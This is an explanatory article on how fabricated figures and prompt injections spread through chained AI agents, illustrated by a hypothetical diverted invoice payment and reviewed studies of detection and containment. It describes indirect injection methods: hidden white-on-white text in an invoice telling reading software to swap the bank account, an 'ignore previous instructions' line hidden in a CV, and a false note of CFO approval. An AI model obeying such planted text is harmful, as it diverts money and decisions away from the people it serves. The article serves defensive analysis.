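# How hallucinations and prompt injections spread through chains of AI agents, and who answers for the harm

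## How agents are chained together, and two ways the chain goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as search, email or payments, to complete a task. Companies increasingly connect several agents so that the text one agent writes becomes the next one's input. An error early in the chain can pass through to the end and result in an action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

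Two kinds of bad output spread this way, and either can lead to the same wrong payment. In a hallucination, or fabrication, a model states something false or unsupported even though nobody has tried to deceive it. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where a model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

On its own, a language model only produces text, predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A tool is ordinary software that the model operates by writing a request in a set format. The program around the model reads the request, carries it out, for example by running a search or sending a payment, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as software that runs this loop, prompting a model, acting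 on the output, and feeding the result into the next prompt.

Organisations tend to end up with several agents because departments automate their own work separately and then need to connect it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up pay. It also lists invoice processing among the typical uses. Often, an agent called an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and decides what to do with their answers. The sub-agents generally work without a view of the whole task. Reid and colleagues keep the word "agent" for systems that choose their own steps, and call a fixed sequence of model calls a "workflow". They add that errors cascade in similar ways through workflows, so the distinction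 matters little for how a false statement spreads.

A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Software companies sometimes use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, reserves it for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and uses "agents as tools" when a manager agent calls a specialist and keeps control. Both arrangements contain handoffs in the wider sense, because text passes from one model to another.

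An agent usually hands off much less information than it had to work with. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, describes a sub-agent that normally starts with a written prompt from the orchestrator but without the orchestrator's conversation. The sub-agent may then open dozens of files, but it sends back only its final message, without the files or tool calls. The orchestrator may summarise even that message before a person reads it. Returning only the final message keeps the main conversation short, which Anthropic presents, with some reason, as a benefit. But it also leaves the orchestrator with a conclusion and without the material it would need to check it.

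Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, find the same gap in chains that developers build with popular open-source frameworks. Each agent receives only its predecessor's text, without source documents, a confidence score, or a record of where each statement came from. The last agent in their test chain, a reviewer of financial reports, could check only whether the report was internally consistent. A human colleague might ask about an odd figure, but according to Reid and colleagues, an agent typically treats flawed input as a valid starting point for its own work.

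Some systems pass on more. In OpenAI's kit, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history by default, though developers can filter it. An agent with the full history might be able to check a figure against the document it came from, but it would also read anything an outsider had hidden in that document.

### Hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any statement the source document did not support, including true ones. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and shows the confusion it has caused. Suppose a model reads a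 passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

Many authors therefore use two terms. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. The first kind conflicts with world knowledge or can't be confirmed by real-world evidence, while the second conflicts with the instructions, examples or earlier text given to the model. If an agent reports an amount that doesn't appear on an invoice it was given, that is a faithfulness hallucination. It is also a factuality hallucination if the amount differs from what the company owes.

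*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to groups of agents, and counts messages from earlier agents as part of the evidence on which an agent should base its answer. Suppose the first agent in a chain invents a figure and the second repeats it accurately. The first agent has made a faithfulness error, but the second has been faithful to its evidence, even though the figure is still false. A test that compares each agent's output with that agent's input will therefore catch the invention only at the first agent.

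Liu and colleagues propose a definition that makes such choices explicit. It requires anyone judging an output to specify a reference world *W* (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Given *W* and *P*, each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims don't count as hallucinations under this definition, whereas the survey includes claims that nobody can verify. The survey's broader usage is more practical for chains of agents, because a payment agent needs an account number that someone can confirm.

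### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a document. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of the indirect form. Indirect injection also matters most for chains inside a company, because an outsider who cannot talk to any of the agents may still be able to send them a document.

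In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a company that uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, because an agent can act as well as recommend. An injected agent may carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it.

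Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers repaired it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection with a flaw in the telephone network. Phone switches once took control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's entry.

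A language model can't separate instructions from data in that way. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an invoice all join a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. A label such as "the following is data" is just more tokens in that sequence. Training can make a model more likely to disregard commands inside labelled data, but can't guarantee that it will. David C concludes that programmers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf.

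### One invoice, two failures

A hypothetical manufacturer pays its suppliers through four agents. A reader agent opens each invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number. A checking agent reviews the extract without seeing the invoice. An orchestrator approves it, and a payment agent sends the money. An invoice for $48,000 arrives from a supplier whose account number ends in 4471. The payment agent sends the $48,000 to an account ending in 9026, and the holder of that account withdraws it.

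In version A, the reader agent made the number up. In version B, someone tampered with the invoice before it arrived, adding an instruction in white text on a white background for any software reading the file to replace the printed account with the one ending in 9026.

| | Version A: fabrication | Version B: injection |
|---|---|---|
| Account printed on the invoice | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 4471 |
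| Hidden text in the invoice | None | Instruction to use the account ending in 9026 |
| Extract that the checking agent reviews | $48,000 to the account ending in 9026 | $48,000 to the account ending in 9026 |
| Text that the payment agent receives | $48,000 to the account ending in 9026 | $48,000 to the account ending in 9026 |

The two examples use the same account number so that everything after the first handoff is the same and only the cause differs. In practice, an account number that a model makes up would almost never be a thief's, and often it would not belong to any account.

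In slides for a security workshop, Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026) list invoice processing and payment approval among the jobs that agents already do. In one of their exercises, an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description claims that the chief financial officer approved it in advance.

Only version B involves an attacker. Singh and Pawar argue that fabrications are a more pervasive problem than attacks because agents can spread them without an attacker, even while following their instructions correctly. Incident counts tend to support this view. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its new list of the top ten risks in language-model applications. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that injection would have missed the list on raw incident counts, while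 misinformation, a category that includes hallucination, ranks near the top by that measure. OWASP says that few clean cases of injection reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. If so, the counts are a poor measure of how often attackers try.

The bad content also enters differently. In version A the reader agent supplies a false premise, which the later agents treat as they would a true one. In version B the reader agent follows an injected instruction but passes on only an account number, so the checking agent faces a false premise in both versions. An attacker can also word an injection so that the instruction itself passes from agent to agent. Anthropic's software now scans a sub-agent's final message for patterns that look like instructions, such as imitations of the software's own control tags, but a bare account number contains no such pattern.

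Someone who still had the invoice file could tell the versions apart by looking for the number ending in 9026. It appears nowhere in the version A file, so comparing the extract with the file exposes the fabrication. The version B file does contain the number, in white text on a white background. Whether the extract is a hallucination then depends on the reference and conflict policy that Liu and colleagues ask for. The extract is false if the reference is the supplier's real bank details, but if the reference is everything in the file, the extract reports one of two competing numbers, and a simple comparison could pass it.

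The workshop exercise shows that a premise can be hard to distinguish from an instruction. An outsider plants a note falsely stating that the chief financial officer has already approved a payment. The note contains no command, but it works because the agent treats it as permission. The presence of an adversary therefore separates prompt injection from hallucination more clearly than whether the text is worded as a statement or a command.

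Unlike a fabrication, an injection is deliberate. The account number in version B leads to an account that the attacker chose, whereas nobody selects a made-up number or plans to profit from it. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may respond differently under identical conditions, because models generate text partly by random sampling. They also describe consistent weak spots in what models can do, so the errors need not be evenly spread. A reader agent might make mistakes on one supplier's invoice layout month after month.

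The two versions also differ in how the error repeats. If the manufacturer ran the version A invoice through the reader agent again, the agent might well produce the correct number. The attacker in version B can send the same hidden text repeatedly, to this manufacturer and to any other company with a similar reader agent. Any one attempt may fail, since sampling also affects how the agent responds to injected text, and David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their wording. But agents that share an underlying model tend to share its weaknesses, so wording that works once is likely to work elsewhere. A few thousand past invoices therefore give a company a usable estimate of how often the reader agent invents a number, but a poor one of how often it will follow a hidden instruction next month, because that depends on an attacker who can see what worked.

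None of this helps the manufacturer on the day of the payment. It is $48,000 short and the supplier is still waiting. In both versions, a clerk could have stopped the transfer by comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices, without knowing which version it was. The number of possible defendants would also complicate any claim for the money. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes people who delegate to an orchestrator, which delegates to further agents, with other parties providing the agents and models. Since the loss is the same in both versions, it is not yet clear why the cause should matter.

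## How a fabricated fact becomes harder to detect at each handoff

Fabrication is easier to study than injection because no attacker adapts to the test. People often estimate the reliability of a chain of agents by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95^5), so nearly one run in four contains an error even though each agent looks reliable by itself.

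The usual estimate of 77% clean runs depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If five agents each make errors in 5% of runs and no two errors fall in the same run, 75% of runs are clean. If all five fail on the same difficult invoices, 95% are clean. The usual estimate is therefore near the bottom of the possible range. Errors probably overlap in practice, since some invoices are harder than others and agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses.

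Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, have data that can test the multiplication on models that were at the frontier in spring 2026. They gave a model a document and an editing task, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category, and then had it reverse the edit in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. They repeated this for ten rounds, or 20 edits, passing only the documents from one session to the next, much as at a handoff. After the first round, GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the originals. Ten rounds at that rate would leave 0.943^10, or 56%, but the measured score was 71.5%. The same calculation predicts 55% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which scored 73.1%, and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.9%.

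The multiplication predicted scores that were too low for all three models, possibly because the parts of a document that are easily damaged are damaged early, and what remains is more likely to survive later rounds. It also didn't reliably predict which model would do better. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%, respectively.

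Agents also repair some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within a run and reports that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model that sees its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, and that larger models are no less prone to this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect goes away when models reason before they answer.

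Multiplying also doesn't account for how an error can change between agents. If one agent makes up a number and the next uses it in a calculation, the result is a second false number, which may need a different check.

### From a wrong number to an approved report

Singh and Pawar built their chain of financial agents to measure this change of form. Its four agents all run on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. The questions come from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert answers. Singh and Pawar used the 140 that produced numbers they could alter. After the researcher agent finished, a script changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It moved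 dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. From this the analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no filing to compare the report with, approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". At the start, anyone with the filing could have found the error by looking up one number. Checking the 8.3% takes the costs for both years, and the supply chain explanation has no number in it to look up. (The false cost is 12.8% too high, which is less than the script's minimum shift of 15%, so the example may not be one of the 346.)

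Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on every agent's output. One was a larger model, gpt-4o, acting as an auditor. It had no documents, so it could only flag claims that seemed suspicious. The other was an ordinary program that compared numbers with the benchmark's answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's original output, and flagged differences of more than 1%. The table gives the detection rate, the share of the 346 planted errors that each detector flagged.

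| Output checked | gpt-4o auditor | Matching program | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the decline in detection happened when the analyst did its calculations and the writer drafted the report. Detection was about the same before and after the reviewer's step. At least one detector flagged 244 of the 346 errors (70.5%) at every stage, while both missed 82 (23.7%) in the final report.

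A detector may miss an error because an agent has left the number out. When Singh and Pawar later ran the chain on a different model without any checks, 39% of the planted numbers were gone by the final report. The paper gives stage-by-stage counts of the surviving numbers only for that later run, so some of the fall in detection may come from errors that disappeared. However, a number's consequences can remain after the number itself is gone. For example, a report might omit the $71.2 billion but keep the 8.3%.

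To test whether a better auditor would solve the problem, Singh and Pawar tried four more models on the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to see. Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. The models did best on percentages, where the planted shifts often produced implausible values, and worse on dollar amounts, where detection ranged from 49% to 86%.

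Singh and Pawar call this limit structural. That seems too strong given how much the better models improved on the weaker ones, but they have a point about plausible numbers. $71.2 billion is plausible for a company of Boeing's size, so an auditor needs the filing or a good memory of it to catch the error. They also estimate that Qwen's detection rate would fall to 60–65% by the final report, but they ran Qwen only on the first output and projected the rest from the decline they had already measured.

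### Checks between the agents

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the whole chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. A check at a handoff, before the next agent sees the text, is called a boundary gate. Each gate in this experiment was a matching program with a tolerance of 2%. When it found a wrong number, it attached an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

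With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with an end check and 16.2% with gates. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% with no check to 68.6% with gates.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a company's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their experiment is less decisive, because the end check could flag errors but nothing could act on them. The reports with an end check were produced by the same process as the unchecked ones, so the difference of 2.3 points is presumably chance. A real company could hold back a flagged report or return it to the researcher. In the earlier detection test, the matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final report, so an end check that could stop a report might prevent much of the harm, though the company would then have to pay for the work twice.

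The reports produced with gates were also less internally consistent. An evaluator scored consistency from 1 to 5, and reports averaged 3.93 with gates and 4.44 with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute the 0.51 difference to the gates. But reports with no check averaged 4.16, and the end check can't have raised that score because it doesn't change the reports. At least some of the 0.51 is therefore noise. Compared with the unchecked reports, those produced with gates scored 0.23 lower.

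The gates' drawback is partly real. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong number was removed but the next agent didn't supply the right one, leaving a gap in the analysis. The evaluator also couldn't reward accuracy, because it didn't have the true figures and would score a fluent report about a false number highly. There was only one false alarm in the 266 cases.

A program can check numbers only against reference values, which the benchmark supplied for these gates. Most companies have no such values for a financial analysis. The manufacturer in the invoice example, however, can check bank details against its records of past payments to the supplier.

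### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for how many errors get past a series of gates. If s1, s2 and s3 are the shares that escape each gate, then

P(survival) = s1 × s2 × s3

The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying the miss rates gives an expected survival rate of 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed after an agent had rounded a number or written it differently.

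A more basic problem is that the multiplication is valid only if each gate's rate is measured on the errors that earlier gates missed. The 48.3% would have to be the share of errors missed by gate 1 that gate 2 also missed. In that case, the three gates together should have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%. Gate 1 alone caught 75.4%, so the other two added only 1.5 points. If gate 2 had caught 51.7% of the errors that gate 1 missed, it would have added almost 13 points.

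The published margins of error support the same reading. The confidence interval for gate 2 runs from 46.2% to 57.2%, about the width expected from a sample of all 346 planted errors. A sample of only the 85 or so that escaped gate 1 would give an interval roughly twice as wide. The three rates therefore appear to be shares of all the planted errors, so there is no good reason to multiply them. The paper's forecast that about 8–12% of errors would survive in a gated chain of six agents relies on the same formula.

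The paper also reports how many planted numbers remained after each agent, which helps explain what the later gates were doing. All figures in this table are shares of the planted errors.

| Output of | Still present, no checks | Still present, with gates | Flagged by the gate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
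| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | No gate |

Gate 1 flagged three-quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst evidently often kept a number despite the note attached to it. Gate 2 flagged mostly the same errors, and after this second warning the share fell to 24.6%.

Singh and Pawar advise companies to pay for the first gate before any other, and consider it worth more than the other two combined. They are right about finding errors, but the second gate may matter a great deal for removing them. However, the writer drops many numbers even without a gate. Nobody ran the chain with only the first gate, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the repeated warning achieved.

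Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the writer's text when gate 3 checked it, so the 89.3% figure doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that almost nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once a writer has put them into prose. If everything gate 3 flagged was among those remaining errors, it caught about 43% of them. The same calculation gives 78% for gate 1 and 74% for gate 2. Errors do become harder to match in prose, but the analyst's calculations made little difference to the share caught.

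### How far the result extends

A script produced the errors in this experiment, and real fabrications may differ. Singh and Pawar did not test shifts below 5%, which they think may be more common in some fields. A gate with a 2% tolerance would miss the smallest of these. The experiment also covered only financial figures in a single straight chain, and errors may spread differently in networks where agents branch or report back.

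Later agents copy an account number digit for digit, whereas they may turn a cost figure into a percentage or a paragraph. Anyone with the supplier's details can therefore check the account number as easily at the last handoff as at the first. A made-up invoice amount is closer to the Boeing case. If another agent adds it to a monthly total and a third explains why spending rose, the original number may no longer appear anywhere.

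The models, gpt-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also small, cheap and dated, and an agent's strength can matter a lot. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested orchestrators that delegated work on tampered documents to sub-agents. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, errors occurred in 0 of 180 runs with the coding product Claude Code and in 1 of 180 with Codex. With a weaker sub-agent, they occurred in 20 and 44 runs respectively. If a company saves money by giving the early steps to a cheap model, its chain may therefore still behave more like Singh and Pawar's than a test of the best models would suggest.

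Nobody appears to have repeated the snowball experiment with frontier models. The closest substitute is the document relay by Laban and colleagues, in which the errors arose without anyone planting them. GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 edits. Tools for reading files and running code didn't help, and GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3% with them and 71.5% without. Results varied widely by type of document, and 17 of the 19 models tested handled Python code without loss. The relay doesn't measure whether a reviewer would notice the damage, so it confirms that errors accumulate in stronger models but not that they become harder to detect.

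### A chain in which errors declined

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the snowball effect. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics that included photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent wrote its own answer after receiving the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They call the ratio of the last hallucination score to the first the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means that errors shrank. It was about 0.64 in the three-agent chains and 0.84 in the two-agent chains.

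To calculate the score, a language model first splits an answer into single factual claims. A program then compares each claim with a list of reference facts and gives it the score

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

where s is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, such as invented entities, and λ sets how much ψ counts. A language model separately judges whether the claim is correct, unsupported, fabricated or contradictory. The score for the whole answer is a weighted average of the two methods, with more weight on the reference facts when they cover the answer well.

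A score of 0.422 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the claims are false. The formula for ψ never gives exactly zero, even for a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly. Similarity is also a loose test of truth. A sentence that puts Boeing's costs at $71.2 billion is very similar to one that puts them at $63.1 billion, so the comparison with reference facts might barely reflect the error that Singh and Pawar followed, and the model acting as judge would have to catch it.

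Such judges can make mistakes when agents discuss each other's work. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that penalised agents for reporting their teammates' errors. The same mistake here would have raised later agents' scores, so it can't explain why those scores fell.

The choice of models explains part of the fall. The 500 chains used three models, and their order can be inferred from their average scores. LLaMA-3-70B averaged 0.272413, which matches the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.417564, exactly midway between the first-agent scores for the two chain lengths. GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and LLaMA always third, so the main result compares different models as well as different positions.

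A separate test by Jamshidi and colleagues ran the three models in all six possible orders, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 in first place, so its lower score in third place suggests that a little over half of the original fall came from building on earlier answers and the rest from ending with LLaMA. Accuracy with GPT-5.3 last was 0.789 or 0.791, no lower than when it went first, so the small loss of accuracy in the main experiment may have more to do with LLaMA than with the length of the chain.

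The design also includes chains with planted errors, which would have allowed a direct comparison with Singh and Pawar, and longer chains of five and seven agents. The paper gives no separate results for either. To measure recovery, the paper matches each claim with the most similar claim in the next answer. Over both handoffs, the next agent corrected 35.2% of claims, weakened the error in 19.4%, left it unchanged in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. Agents deleted another 11.4% of claims, so some of the improvement came from removing claims rather than correcting them. In 3.8% of cases, they distorted or removed a claim that had been true.

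### Whether access to the evidence explains the difference

In Singh and Pawar's chain, each agent saw only its predecessor's text. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the prompt and the full history, which could explain why errors shrank. But their agents had no source documents either. They could correct a claim about photosynthesis from what the models had learned in training, whereas if the first agent had got Boeing's costs wrong, the later ones could not have found the true figures in the prompt or the history. The tasks also differed. Jamshidi's agents each revised an answer to the same question, which gives more opportunity to fix a fact than calculating a percentage from it does. Neither study varied what the agents could see while keeping everything else the same.

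Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of evidence in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave a receiving agent a question and enough evidence to answer it, with or without a draft answer from another agent. Across five question sets, five receiving models answered 2,667 items correctly without a draft. With a draft, they got 297 of those wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. These rates include items where the draft was right, so wrong drafts must cause errors more often than the average suggests.

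Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the reversals and found that in 77 the receiver had copied the draft's specific wrong answer. Labelling the draft as a teammate's work or as unverified tool output made no clear difference. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first didn't help, and neither did letting it answer before it saw the draft. In some cases, the receiver cited the correct passage in its reasoning and still gave the wrong answer. Access to evidence protects an agent most of the time, but a company can't assume that an agent with the right document will use it.

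Evidence seems to help more when it openly contradicts the error. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, an outdated conclusion along with the underlying evidence. All of them tended to follow the conclusion when no current note contradicted it, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 points, but the stronger models stayed accurate when such a note was included. Errors in an agent's stored memory also persist. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of the wrong values that researchers planted in memory were still there at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the false record.

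Agents also neglect evidence in longer runs. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often contrary evidence prevents a failure.

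The best sign that clean copies of the source help is an experiment in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, in which Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in the material for a set of questions and tested six ways of organising agents. Accuracy fell by about 2–4 points on average when only one agent received the error, and by 16–27 points when every agent received the same corrupted material. This is a reason for the manufacturer to give the checking agent its own copy of the invoice. That would help if the reader agent invents an account number, but not if the invoice itself is false.

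## How the connections between agents affect the spread of an error

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. It affects how often an agent encounters a false claim and how many agents have a chance to object to it. In a straight chain, each agent reads only its predecessor's work, so an error has a single route to the end. Many systems have more routes. In a star, an orchestrator exchanges messages with several sub-agents that don't read each other's work. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

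### A contagion model

Xie and colleagues treat a false claim as an infection that spreads to agents through what they read. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. In the invoice example, the payment agent adopts the false account number by paying into that account, even if it never comments on the number.

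The model gives each agent a probability s of holding the claim and updates it after every round of messages:

s(next) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × q

The first half is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round, for example because a tool returns something that contradicts it. The second half is the chance that the agent didn't hold the claim but now picks it up from someone. If it reads k other agents, whose own probabilities are s1 to sk, then

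q = 1 − (1 − βs1) × (1 − βs2) × … × (1 − βsk)

The spread probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round.

Suppose β, the probability that an agent picks up the claim from reading one infected agent, is 0.37. If it reads three infected agents, the probability that it picks up the claim from none of them is (1 − 0.37)³, or 25%, so it picks up the claim 75% of the time.

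To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. They planted a random codeword with one agent and counted any other agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. They chose the values of β and δ that best reproduced the spread.

| Topology | β | δ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
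| One-way chain ("layered") | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The recovery rates are close to zero, but they are weak evidence of how often agents correct mistakes. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it.

The spread probabilities are also hard to interpret. β is supposed to describe how susceptible an agent is to a single message, and the topology enters the equation separately, so β should be similar for every topology. But it is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. Each agent in the mesh reads four others, and at β = 0.37 the chance that at least one of them passes the codeword on is 84%, fairly close to the chain's 92%. Receiving the same message from four agents apparently adds less than four independent chances would, so the fitted β is lower.

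Each fit also adjusts two numbers to match only four later rounds, so a close match isn't surprising. The model was typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points in the codeword tests and by about 17 points on logs of simulated attacks. In those logs, β was 0.22 and 0.47 for two star systems and 0.59 and 0.99 for two chains, so a company can't determine its own β from the shape of its system.

### The condition for early growth

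Xie and colleagues also derive a test of whether a single small error will grow. While few agents hold the claim, every s is small. That allows two simplifications. First, 1 − s is close to 1. Second, the chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens is close to the sum of their probabilities, so q is approximately β(s1 + … + sk). The update becomes

s(next) ≈ (1 − δ) × s + β × (s1 + … + sk)

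Suppose the infection has settled into a pattern in which, for every agent, the infection probabilities of the agents it reads add up to the same multiple of its own. The largest such multiple is the network's spectral radius, ρ. In a mesh of five agents with equal probabilities, each agent reads four others, so ρ is 4. In a star with an orchestrator and four sub-agents, the orchestrator in this pattern is twice as likely to be infected as each sub-agent, and ρ is 2.

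Replacing the sum with ρ × s gives s(next) ≈ (1 − δ + βρ) × s. The error grows if the number in brackets is greater than 1, which means

βρ > δ

The mesh passes this test easily, since 0.37 × 4 is 1.48 and δ is only 0.025.

In a strictly one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its sum is zero. For any nonzero multiple, the first agent's probability would have to be zero, then the second's, and so on down the chain. The spectral radius is therefore zero, and the condition predicts no sustained growth. Yet 92% of the agents in the one-way chain ended up with the codeword.

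The spectral radius condition concerns errors that compound over repeated rounds. An invoice that passes once through the manufacturer's four agents doesn't loop back, but it can still carry an error. If each agent passes the error on with probability 0.92, the error gets through all three handoffs 0.92³, or 78%, of the time. For a single pass, this calculation is more useful than the spectral radius.

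The other layered group in the table may contain feedback. Xie and colleagues gave each of the four neighbouring pairs in the chain a 30% chance of a link back, drawn once at the start of the experiment. The chance that the draw produced no links back was 24%. A single one would create a loop between two agents and raise ρ to 1, which is enough to meet the condition, since 0.85 is far above 0.02. But the infection reached fewer agents in this group than in the strictly one-way chain. With 20 runs each, the difference may be chance, but it doesn't support using the condition to rank the two designs.

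The condition also does little to distinguish between designs that contain loops. Any loop makes ρ at least 1, and all the fitted recovery rates are 0.025 or less, so every group with a loop meets the condition. In these experiments, the condition shows only whether the agents form a loop, which a company could see from a diagram of its system. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

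### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how an error spreads in six open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, with three or four agents in each group. The researchers planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and followed it through the group.

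They call the first weakness cascade amplification. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in LangChain, the sixth, 89.2% had. Some of these groups included a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the spread.

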